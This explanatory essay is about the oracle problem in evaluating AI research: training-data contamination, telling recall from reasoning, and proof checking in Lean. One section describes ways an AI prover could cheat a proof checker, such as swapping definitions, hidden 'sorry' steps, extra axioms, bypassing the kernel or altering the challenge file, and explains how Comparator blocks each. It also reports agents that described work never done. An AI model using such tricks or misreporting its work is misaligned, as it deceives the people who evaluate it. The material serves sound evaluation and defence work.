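# The oracle problem in AI research evaluation: answers already in the training data, and what proof checkers can settle

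## What is the oracle problem in evaluating AI research?

In software testing, an oracle is a way to determine whether a program's output is correct, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. The same problem arises when evaluating AI systems on research tasks, such as proving theorems or designing algorithms. An AI system may also have seen the answer in its training data, a problem that ordinary software does not raise.

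In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked language models, among other tasks, to invent a fast method for finding shortest paths. Given a network of N points joined by links whose lengths are never negative, the program has to find the shortest route from one point to each of the others in a number of steps that grows no faster than N². A capable model will answer with the algorithm that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, which keeps a provisional distance for every point. In each round, the algorithm takes the nearest point whose distance is not yet final, marks that distance as final, and checks whether going through this point shortens the route to any of its neighbours. There are N rounds, and each scans at most N points, so the number of steps grows no faster than N².

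The evaluator runs the program on test networks under a time limit, to rule out slower methods that find the same distances. On a densely linked network of N points, the older Bellman–Ford algorithm needs up to about N³ steps. For a thousand points, that is roughly a billion steps, compared with a million for Dijkstra's method. Dijkstra's method passes, which gives the evaluator good reason to think that the program works. But the test doesn't show whether the model can invent algorithms, because Dijkstra's method is in textbooks and all over the web, and a model that had memorized it would have produced the same program. Zhao and colleagues assume that existing models saw every algorithm this well known in training, so they tried to remove the algorithm from the models before setting the task.

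### The term and its origin

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. The simplest oracle is an expected result, written down in advance. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay, describes a common variant, a reference program that generates the expected results.

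Barr and colleagues define an oracle more generally, as a function that takes a record of what the tester did and how the system responded, and returns true or false. Such a function is easy to write for a program that squares numbers, since it only has to check that the output o equals i² for the input i. The function may be partial, meaning that it gives no verdict on some tests. They judge an oracle D by comparing it with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that is always right. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a) for every test a, so that whatever it accepts is correct. It is complete if G(a) implies D(a), so that it accepts everything correct. We can apply the same terms to whole programs. A finite test suite for shortest paths with a fair time limit is then complete but not sound, since a faulty program can pass if it fails only on networks that the suite leaves out.

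Some programs have no usable oracle. In a 1982 paper, Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists, or if working out the right output is possible in theory but too laborious in practice. Often people write such a program precisely because they do not have the answer. Testers then rely on partial substitutes. They can write a second program independently and compare the two, or they can test a relation that must hold between outputs, which is called metamorphic testing. For example, doubling the length of every link in a network must double every shortest distance, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct distances in advance. When no such substitute is available, a person has to judge the output.

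The phrase "oracle problem" spread from software in general to machine learning. In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) call testing learned systems "a particularly pernicious instance" of the problem, because people build these systems to answer questions that have no previous answer. Writers on AI research have since used "oracle" in several ways. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) define it as a function O(Q, C) that returns 1 if the candidate solution C to a research question Q is fully correct and 0 otherwise. Evaluators in research mathematics usually have no such function, so Son, Yang and colleagues score a candidate by how much it helps a model with related problems whose answers are known. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), on false positives in AI-assisted science, defines an oracle as an independent verifier that a fake cannot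 pass with little effort.

Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, gives an example of what happens without an oracle. Ballı was measuring how well three language models tell true answers from false ones, and had two of the three write the false answers in Turkish. A wrong setting cut many of these down to a few words, which produced an apparent gap of 32 percentage points between one model's accuracy in Turkish and in English. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and statistical checks only made it look firmer. Reading the raw text exposed the problem, and the gap disappeared when Ballı corrected the setting.

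In all these uses, the oracle determines whether an output is correct. None of them covers a system that has already seen the answer, so including contaminated training data in the oracle problem extends the term beyond its settled usage. Most of the literature discusses that trouble separately, as contamination or leakage. The extension makes sense because an answer key can serve as an oracle for ordinary software when the program has no access to the key. If a language model has memorized the key, a match shows only that the model's copy agrees with the original.

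### Correctness and provenance

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. In principle, the training data include nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. Contamination means that the training data include the answer to a test item, or material that reveals it.

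Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, illustrate the consequence with two students who both score 92% in an exam, one by working through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. The marks alone do not distinguish them. An examiner of a model is worse off, because outsiders generally cannot inspect its training data. *Benchmark Contamination* also shows that contamination includes more than leaked test questions. The training text may contain the documents on which a question was based. It may report an outcome that the question asks the model to predict, e.g. which gene causes a disease, if the discovery came before the model's cutoff. It may contain so many questions of one pattern that a new one needs little thought. A system with web access can also look up the answer during the test, a leak that does not involve the training data. In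 an audit of 41 documents, about half of them evaluation papers and the rest releases from seven organisations, Angulo and colleagues found none that dealt with all of these routes. The two coders agreed only weakly, so the audit's finer figures deserve little weight.

An evaluator therefore has to establish both whether an answer is correct and where it came from (its provenance). The model may have produced the answer or its decisive step from memory of training text (recall), reasoned its way there from other knowledge without having stored the answer (derivation), or done some mixture of the two.

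A model can appear to do a good deal of reasoning and still give a wrong answer. One algebra question in Son and colleagues' material has the answer 11,504. A model correctly reduced the question to counting a certain family of sets, but then confused that family with another and answered 170. By contrast, *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) reports six results that no one had before, three from GPT-5.4 Pro and three from GPT-5.6 Sol. Each either settles an open question or improves on the best published value.

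| | Recalled | Derived |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Dijkstra's algorithm, written out from memory of a textbook | One of the six new results of GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| **Incorrect** | Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, repeated with the gap that Percy Heawood found in 1890 | The answer 170 to the question whose answer is 11,504 |

A test suite or a proof checker sorts answers into the rows of this table, but not into the columns. An observation shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. A model that has stored Dijkstra's algorithm will almost certainly pass the tests, whereas a model that must derive it may fail. The ratio P(pass | derivation) / P(pass | recall) is therefore at most about 1, so any shift in the odds from a pass is towards recall. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reaches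 a similar conclusion about benchmarks labelled as reasoning tests: models can also get the right answers from memorised text and loose association, and the accuracy figure does not show which process produced them.

Testing a model's memory directly gives only limited evidence of whether it recalled an answer. The benchmark *FrontierOR* (2026) takes its optimisation problems from published papers and includes an audit in which each model sees only a paper's title and must describe the paper's problem and method. A judge with the full paper then looks for details that are hard to infer from the title. Such details suggest that the model knows the paper, but they do not prove that it used that memory on the problem. Even if the model gives none, the paper may still have been in its training data.

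### Known results and new results

A test of research ability can ask for a known result or a new one. A known result is easy to grade because the literature supplies the answer and often a way of checking it, but a model trained on that literature may recall the answer. If the result is new, the model cannot have memorized it, but there is also no existing answer to grade against.

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) shows how much access to the literature can change a score. Seven AI agents attempted a set of mathematical problems, 40 of which had been solved during 2026. Their proofs counted only if they passed two checkers for Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. No agent solved more than 7 of the 40 without access to outside sources, but the best agent solved 27 with the live web, nearly always after fetching the published solution. The checkers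 were equally strict in both conditions, so a reader who saw only the verified proofs would have mistaken the second result for a large gain in mathematical ability.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on research tasks that had no reference answer. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and listed the conditions that a successful follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote all 15 papers. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Such conditions make grading possible, but a paper could meet all of them and still draw a wrong conclusion. The judge was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents tested.

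Fields differ greatly in how well anyone can grade a new result. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank checks in eight tiers by how independent the verdict is of the system under evaluation. Proof assistants such as Lean come first, followed by executable tests, then physical measurements and simulators. Human expert judgement is sixth, and a model's own opinion is last. They write that theorem proving has a "free, sound oracle", and almost no other field of research has one.

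The upper tiers consist largely of verifiers, which are mechanical oracles, such as a proof checker or a test suite, that can judge an answer without a stored one. Verifiers make it much easier to ask for something new. Wang and colleagues built their benchmark on this, with 113 mostly unsolved problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Some of the problems require an exact formula for a constant. The verifier evaluates the proposed formula and compares up to 20 digits of the result with a value computed by other means. A match is strong evidence for the formula but does not prove it.

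Most open problems call for a proof of a general statement and offer no single object to check, as *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of open conjectures, observes. Where a task does ask for an object, the object may not exist. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of such tasks, estimates that between 10 and 40% of its problems are unsolvable, so a failure may not be evidence of a model's limits. Recall can also still play some part in solving an open problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical statements in Lean, acknowledges that models may have read informal discussions or partial results, and that any new proof will in time enter the training data of later models.

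A rediscovery experiment tests whether a system can reach a known result, the target result, after the experimenter has removed it or withheld access to it. This keeps grading easy while making recall harder. Yang (2025) proposed one version in *Unlearning as Ablation*. The experimenter picks a theorem or an algorithm, trains the model further until it has lost both the target result and the restatements and lemmas that lead to it, and then asks for a new derivation from permitted axioms and tools. An "external oracle", such as a proof assistant or a hidden test suite, checks whether the derivation succeeds. The paper reports no experiment.

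Withholding by date is simpler but can be unreliable. For 55 of the 110 recently solved problems that Yao and colleagues collected, the published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics. A later model from the same developer may have inherited that work even if its stated cutoff is earlier than the solution, so for each model the team excludes the problems that its lineage solved.

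## Why can recall not be cleanly separated from reasoning?

An answer can be entirely recalled, entirely derived, or any mixture of the two. One example is the proof that infinitely many primes, such as 3, 7, 11 and 19, leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Suppose that p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are all of these primes, and let N = 4p₁p₂…pₙ − 1, which also leaves a remainder of 3. Since N is odd, each of its prime factors leaves a remainder of 1 or 3. If they all left a remainder of 1, their product N would too, so at least one leaves a remainder of 3. That factor cannot be on the list, because every prime on the list divides N + 1, and no prime divides both N and N + 1.

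A model that prints this proof may have had a great deal of help from its training text, or very little.

| What the training text contains | What remains for the model to do |
|---|---|
| The proof, word for word | Copy it |
| The same proof in other words, other notation or another language | Recognise the match and rewrite it |
| Dirichlet's theorem: the sequence a, a + d, a + 2d, … contains infinitely many primes if a and d have no common factor | Set a = 3 and d = 4 |
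| The lemma that a number with remainder 3 has a prime factor with remainder 3 | Find a suitable N and finish the argument |
| Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes | Change N and find the lemma |

The first two rows match categories in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026), which distinguishes exact contamination, where a test item appears verbatim, from syntactic contamination, where it appears in a superficially altered form such as a paraphrase. Versions in another language are harder to find, because a search for matching text misses them. The lower rows look more like what people learn in an ordinary mathematical education.

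One could easily add rows between these. A textbook might prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 5 on division by 6, and a reader who has followed that proof could adapt it by changing little more than the numbers. The number of similar problems a model has seen also matters. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may still need several steps of reasoning to solve the next problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern. They define memorization as near-exact reproduction that survives only small changes of wording, but no particular number of changed words marks where memorization ends. In the last two rows, the model recalls something and then reasons with it, so one proof contains both recall and reasoning. An experimenter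 who wants to delete the theorem from a model must also decide how many of these rows to delete with it, i.e. where its forget-closure ends.

### What a correct answer is worth

The effect of memorization on the evidence can be large, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an evaluator gives a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that a model can derive a certain result. If it can, it succeeds with probability 0.9. If it cannot, it succeeds with some probability s, which depends on what it has stored. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model can derive the result, given that it succeeded, is

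(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × s).

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can solve a problem by reasoning, and that a model with this ability would succeed 90% of the time. If the model has memorized the answer, it would often succeed even without the ability, say 85% of the time. A success then raises the evaluator's estimate only from 0.30 to about 0.31 (0.27 / 0.865). If the model has not memorized the answer and would succeed only 2% of the time without the ability, the same success raises the estimate to about 0.95 (0.27 / 0.284).

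Evaluators seldom know whether the model memorized the answer, and even a small chance that it did makes a success much weaker evidence of reasoning. If that chance is 10%, s is 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.103, and the probability after a success drops from 0.95 to about 0.79.

Partial help gives values in between. If a model that could not find the whole proof alone succeeds 40% of the time because it has stored the lemma, the probability is about 0.49. But the hypothesis is vague in this case, because a model that completes the proof from the lemma has still derived something. The calculation depends on where the derivation is taken to start, and the mathematics does not determine that.

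### How memory and reasoning mix inside models

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated which training documents a model draws on when it reasons. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of the line through two points. The team then ranked the documents by influence, an estimate of how much the probability of the model's answer would change if a document had more weight in training.

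For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The influential documents for slope questions often gave the method instead, as a formula or code. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others. This resembles the last row of the table above, where a model recalls a technique and applies it to a new case.

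The sample covered only part of the training data, so the models might have copied from rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions they found the answers to intermediate steps in sampled documents that had little influence on the models' output. However, doing arithmetic and calculating slopes are very different from research.

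A model can also store a fact that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 further training on about 25,000 statements giving the distance and direction of five unnamed places from known cities. One place, "City 50337", was really Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and no statement identified a place. The models could still name the right city 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning. Putting up to 200 of the statements in the prompt worked less well, which suggests that the models had inferred the answer during training and were recalling it when asked. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends this work to models that use facts from training documents to interpret examples they meet later.

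The set-up was favourable, with thousands of similarly formatted statements about each place. The models did poorly on harder tasks, such as working out which two functions had together produced a list of numbers.

More recent experiments found that models often fail to combine facts stored separately. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 fictional people. The models correctly answered up to 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of questions that joined two, such as the birthday of someone's closest friend. Adding training text that joined facts about some of the people raised the score for those people to about 75% at best, but did not improve it for the others.

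Larger models do better, though not reliably. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with written reasoning switched off. The models combined two remembered facts correctly 37–64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time, although they knew every fact. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, they were correct at least 94% of the time on chains of up to three facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens (word fragments), reached about 50% accuracy on a two-step question about birth years. Putting 500 tokens of background text before the question removed most of their advantage over guessing.

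The contrast with City 50337 probably comes from what training rewards. Knowing that the city is Paris helps a model predict every distance in the data, but working out a friend's birthday doesn't help it predict the text of separate biographies. So a model that has read all the lemmas behind a theorem may still have to write out the steps that connect them to reach the theorem.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate recall from reasoning inside the model's weights. They measured curvature, which is how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights shift slightly in a given direction. When curvature is averaged over many texts, directions the model uses for many of them have high curvature, while directions it uses for a single memorized passage look almost flat. The team removed the flat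 directions from parts of three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and tested the edited model.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edit separates the extremes well, but arithmetic and factual knowledge fall in between. When asked to add up three flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote the same working as before, down to 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The edit impaired recall of rare facts, such as the names of chief executives, much more than recall of common ones. Merullo and colleagues cannot say whether the edit removed memorized sums or damaged precise machinery for calculating them. They also warn that the deleted passages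 may come back with further training.

### Methods of detecting contamination

Even if no test can separate recall from reasoning, an evaluator can still ask whether the answer was in the training data. Outsiders can seldom search that data, so most methods examine the model's behaviour instead. Some check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the exact words of a test item. This is weak evidence, because a model may also assign high probability to text that was not in its training data.

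Another method is to give the model the first part of a problem and ask it to continue. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any problem exactly.

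The leak had misled other researchers. Several teams had reported that Qwen2.5 improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers, even when the rewards were random. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training with freshly generated arithmetic, only accurate rewards produced a steady improvement.

Completion tests can give false alarms when the missing part is easy to guess. For example, Llama3.1-8B completed 5% of LiveMathBench items when the prompt contained 80% of each problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) avoids this by counting a test item only if no part of it was in the prompt. The experimenters let base models, which have had only pretraining, keep writing after they had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out 96.3% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark with their reference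 solutions, and even reproduced the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9.1% of the problems and solutions.

Marking every leaked item as wrong cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last of four models. That adjustment may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. But the matching rule undercounts leaks because it ignores paraphrases and different solutions, so a low leakage figure is poor evidence that a model did not see the problems in training. For example, HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, yet ERNIE's leakage there was only 6.1%, presumably because the reference solutions differ.

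Evaluators can also compare scores on old items with scores on fresh or altered ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes such a comparison on 89 software tasks. Changes to the requirements or the starting code lowered the success rate of Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%, and that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Memorization could explain these drops, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

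A model sometimes shows signs of recall by stating rules it was never given. One task required a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach but did not specify vocal ranges. When the experimenters asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Harmony textbooks also give standard ranges, so this example alone is not conclusive. But the model listed at least one apparent hidden rule on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3.

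Contamination scores can also disappear while the underlying problem remains. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) used a detector that puts other items from the same benchmark before a test item. These examples normally make the test item easier to predict, so the detector counts the item as memorized if they make it harder. On GSM8K, four recent models scored between 21% and 78%, and an older model whose training data predates the benchmark scored 1.3%.

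The team then redefined the arithmetic operators separately for each problem, so that a + b might mean a + b − 2, and recalculated the answers. The stories and the order of the steps stayed the same. Every model's contamination score fell to 0.0. Yet Qwen3-4B's final answers to the altered problems matched the original key 42.0% of the time and the new key only 0.20%. Senatorov and colleagues attribute this to memorized answers. A model that ignored the new definitions and did ordinary arithmetic would produce the same pattern, so the result does not prove recall. It does show that a contamination score of zero on altered text is weak evidence of what the model has kept from the original.

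### Why detection fails on reasoning models

Contamination is harder to detect in reasoning models because they write out long chains of steps before they answer, and because most of them have been trained with reinforcement learning. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training it on half of the questions from six benchmarks, along with solutions written by a stronger model. Its average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after the same training without the leak.

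The team then applied ten detectors and measured how often each gave a higher score to a question the model had seen than to one it had not. Guessing would give 50%. The best detector averaged 89%, and several others about 73%. After brief reinforcement learning on other questions, every detector did worse. The model kept most of the benefit of the leak, and its average score was still five points above that of a model that had gone through both stages without it.

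Most of these detectors look for a difference between the probabilities the model assigns to seen and unseen material. Reinforcement learning made the model more confident about both, and the difference shrank. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to a common feature of the training method that reweights the model's sampled answers and limits how much each one can change the model. A simpler method without that feature preserved the difference, and adding the feature made detection harder again.

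Detection was even worse when the team trained already finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Almost all the detectors performed close to chance, because the models had also become more confident on similar questions they had never seen. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, got better results by examining how a model's internal layers respond, but outsiders cannot do this if the developer keeps the model's weights private.

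Written reasoning can also hide memorization. A model that already knows the answer can still write a plausible solution, and a reader cannot tell whether the steps led to the answer. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore make the model answer at once, with no written steps. They compare its accuracy on the original questions and on versions that have new wording and numbers but need the same steps. A model that can calculate the answers without writing steps should do about equally well on both. If it does much better on the originals, it has probably stored a shortcut from question to answer.

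This also addresses paraphrased leaks, which completion tests miss. When Lan and colleagues tried a completion test on Qwen2.5-Math, the overlap with the true text, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.62 for the original MATH problems and 0.27 for paraphrased ones.

The approach suits questions with a short numerical answer. It is hard to apply to theorems and algorithms, because a proof consists of its steps, and a model that is not allowed to write steps cannot give a proof.

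### Distance from what the model has stored

Human researchers also build on memory. A student who knows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, and adapts it to primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, has done real mathematics. On this view, no person meets a standard that requires reasoning without recall, and it is better to ask how much an answer differs from anything the model had stored.

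In an online post, Abram Demski relays a second-hand anecdote about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work and found no help on the internet. A language model suggested a cause and a modified set-up, which solved the problem. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had taken it from somewhere, but further searching found no source. Demski draws the weak conclusion that the model had generalised from loosely related chemistry. He was replying to Cole Wyeth, who had claimed that language models had produced no new insights in any science. The six new mathematical results from GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol have since made that claim out of date.

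A commenter on the post compares human insight in mathematics to a search, in which a mathematician thinks of several half-formed generalisations, rejects most of them, and sometimes finds a useful trick in one that failed. If insight works this way, a model that recombines remembered techniques and tests the results is doing something similar.

This is a good reason to stop asking for a yes or no, but distance from the training data is hard to measure. The chemist's failed search shows only that the idea was hard to find, and the training data may have included it in other words or another language. Even a complete search of that data could mislead, since GPT-3.5 learned the identity of City 50337 from text that never stated it. There is also no agreed unit of distance. The result about primes with remainder 3 follows from Dirichlet's theorem by one substitution, while adapting Euclid's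 proof takes several steps, but a model may have practised those steps thousands of times.

The importance of separating recall from reasoning depends on the purpose. The chemist needed a working synthesis and had no reason to care where the idea came from. But the source matters to someone who wants to predict whether a model can solve an open problem, because the training data may contain nothing similar for the model to recall.

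## How do proof checkers and execution tests judge an answer without an answer key?

An evaluator who has no answer key can use Lean to check a proof, or can run a proposed algorithm and examine its output.

### A small theorem in Lean

Let p and q be any two statements, such as "n is even" and "n is greater than 10". If "p and q" is true, then so is "q and p". In Lean, this theorem and its proof take two lines:

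```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The symbol ∧ means "and". The text before the sign := is the statement, and the text after it is the proof.

Every expression in Lean has a type, which specifies what kind of thing it is. For example, 7 : Nat means that the number 7 has the type Nat, for natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and its members are its proofs. So h : p ∧ q means that h is a proof of "p and q", which the theorem assumes. Proving the theorem requires writing an expression, or term, of type q ∧ p.

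The kernel, Lean's small core program, works out the type of the proposed term from the inside outwards:

1. By assumption, h has type p ∧ q.
2. And.right turns a proof of "a and b" into a proof of b, so And.right h has type q.
3. And.left turns a proof of "a and b" into a proof of a, so And.left h has type p.
4. And.intro combines a proof of a and a proof of b into a proof of "a and b". Here it receives a proof of q and then a proof of p, so the whole term has type q ∧ p.
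5. This is the type in the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the author had put And.left h first, the term would have had type p ∧ q, and the kernel would have rejected it.

Longer proofs work the same way. A proof that p implies q is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs* calls this match between proofs and functions the Curry–Howard isomorphism. A proof about every natural number is also a function, which takes a number n and returns a proof of the statement for that n. Sometimes the kernel also has to calculate. To accept that 2 + 2 = 4, it can reduce the left side to 4 and check that the two sides are the same.

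Most people write large proofs with tactics instead of writing the terms directly. Tactics are commands such as "split this goal into two", and Lean builds the term from them. A VIASM (2026) lecture proves the swap theorem with four tactics, which produce the same term as the direct proof. Tactics can be complicated programs with bugs, but the kernel checks whatever term they produce, so according to the Lean manual, such bugs do not threaten the system's soundness. The guide *What is the kernel?* quotes Adam Chlipala's name for this design, the "de Bruijn criterion". To believe a proof, one need only trust the small program that checks it, regardless of how anyone found the proof or whether a language model wrote the tactics.

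### Axioms and "sorry"

Mathematics in Lean normally rests on three axioms beyond the rules of its type system. The first, propext, makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Quot.sound lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, such as 13 and 1 when counting hours on a clock. Classical.choice picks a member from any type that has at least one.

Users can add their own axioms, and Lean cannot check whether these are consistent. Lean's *Axioms* illustrates the danger with an axiom stating that False, the statement with no proof, is true. One line then proves that 2 = 5 from this axiom.

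A Lean user can leave a step for later by writing "sorry" in its place. Lean then compiles the file with a warning and treats the step as proved. It does this with sorryAx, which can prove anything and is not one of Lean's three standard axioms. If the "sorry" is in a lemma that a theorem relies on only indirectly, the editor will still show a tick beside the theorem. The command #print axioms reveals the gap because it lists every axiom a proof uses, directly or through other results.

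### Searching for a proof and checking one

The kernel accepts any term of the right type, so it can check a proof without a reference proof to compare it with. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes passes, and so does a proof by a completely different route, even one that nobody has seen before. The kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Under the rule in *Formal Conjectures*, a solution is correct if and only if the kernel accepts it without forbidden axioms. The public leaderboard run by the developers of Lean gives credit only for correctness, not for readability or reusability.

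The statement to be proved, by contrast, has to exist in advance. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. The Lean version proved a statement from *Formal Conjectures*, in which OpenAI changed only technical details, such as the notation and the list of imported files.

Finding a proof can be much harder than checking one. If a proof needs 20 steps and there are 50 plausible moves at each, there are 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴, possible sequences, and perhaps only a few reach the goal. A mathematician or a model must find one of these by insight or well-guided search, while the kernel only has to check the 20 steps it receives.

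The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares checkers for Lean, shows how cheap this is in practice. Its largest test is the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main library, which people have written over many years and which fills 5.9 gigabytes in exported form. The official kernel checks all of it in 33.7 minutes of processor time, and the fastest independent checker takes 63 seconds. A file named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations takes the official kernel 11.2 minutes. (The site estimates these times from the number of instructions that each checker executes.)

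Checking time does not depend only on a proof's length, since a short proof can require a lot of calculation. The official kernel takes 35.5 seconds to check one 1.2-megabyte test file, which is more than 80 times slower per megabyte than Mathlib. These checks still take only seconds or minutes of computing, and no expert has to read anything.

A proof is easy to check only once it is written in Lean. A mathematician can cite a standard theorem in a line, but if that theorem is missing from Mathlib, someone has to prove it in Lean first, which may take more work than the new argument itself.

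### When the prover may cheat

The tick in the editor and the list of axioms are usually enough for a person who honestly wants to prove a theorem. But an AI system that is rewarded for accepted proofs might get a file accepted without proving anything. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, and recommends its strictest check, a tool called Comparator, for cases such as prize competitions and "unaligned AI".

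Comparator works with two files. The evaluator writes the challenge, which contains the theorem with "sorry" in place of a proof. The prover supplies the solution, which should contain the same theorem with a real proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's own documentation, the check runs as follows:

1. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, which limits where the running code can write. Lean files can contain code that runs during compilation, and without a sandbox this code could alter the challenge or forge the verdict.
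2. It exports each compiled file to a simpler format, because the compiled files themselves could carry an attack.
3. It checks that the theorem's statement is identical in both files, along with every definition that the statement uses.
4. It checks that the proof uses no axioms beyond those the evaluator permits, normally the standard three.
5. It replays the whole solution through the kernel from the beginning.

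Suppose the task is to prove the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. A cheating prover could prove an easier theorem and give it the same name. It could also keep the statement's text but redefine "prime" to mean "odd", which makes the statement trivially true. Both tricks fail at step 3, while adding the conjecture as an axiom or hiding a "sorry" in a lemma fails at step 4.

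Step 5 deals with provers that bypass the kernel. Lean has a debugging option that turns off the kernel's check, and code in a file can also insert an unchecked theorem into Lean's records. Neither affects the replay, because Comparator does not rely on the prover's compilation.

The evaluator must also protect the environment around the tool. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Comparator to grade proofs of open problems and runs it in a separate container from the model's. Only the text of the solution passes between the two, so a model can rewrite its own copy of Mathlib or Lean without affecting the copy that Comparator uses. For the same reason, the evaluator should not compile the solution beforehand in the same environment as the challenge, since the solution's code might alter the challenge.

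Comparator is less reliable for tasks that ask for an answer as well as a proof. Suppose a task asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by having the prover fill in a blank and prove that its answer is equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the prover can fill in the hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. The three guarantees (same statement, permitted axioms, accepted by the kernel) don't rule this out, so the documentation requires an additional check, possibly by a person. For yes-or-no questions, the evaluator can avoid the blank by asking for a proof of either the statement or its negation, as Adamczewski and Bloom do.

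### What the evaluator still has to trust

After these checks, the evaluator still relies on the soundness of Lean's logic, on the kernel and Comparator being free of relevant bugs, and on the sandbox, which depends on the operating system and the hardware. Comparator can reduce the reliance on one kernel by also running nanoda, a kernel that other developers wrote independently in Rust, so that a false proof must get past both.

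There is good evidence that the official kernel is reliable. In the Lean Kernel Arena, which compares it with more than thirty other checkers, it rejects all 97 invalid proofs and accepts all 150 valid ones. But it is not infallible. In July 2026 its developers fixed a bug that a malicious file could exploit even through Comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*.

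The evaluator also has to trust that the challenge expresses the intended mathematics, because a misformalised statement can have a perfectly valid proof.

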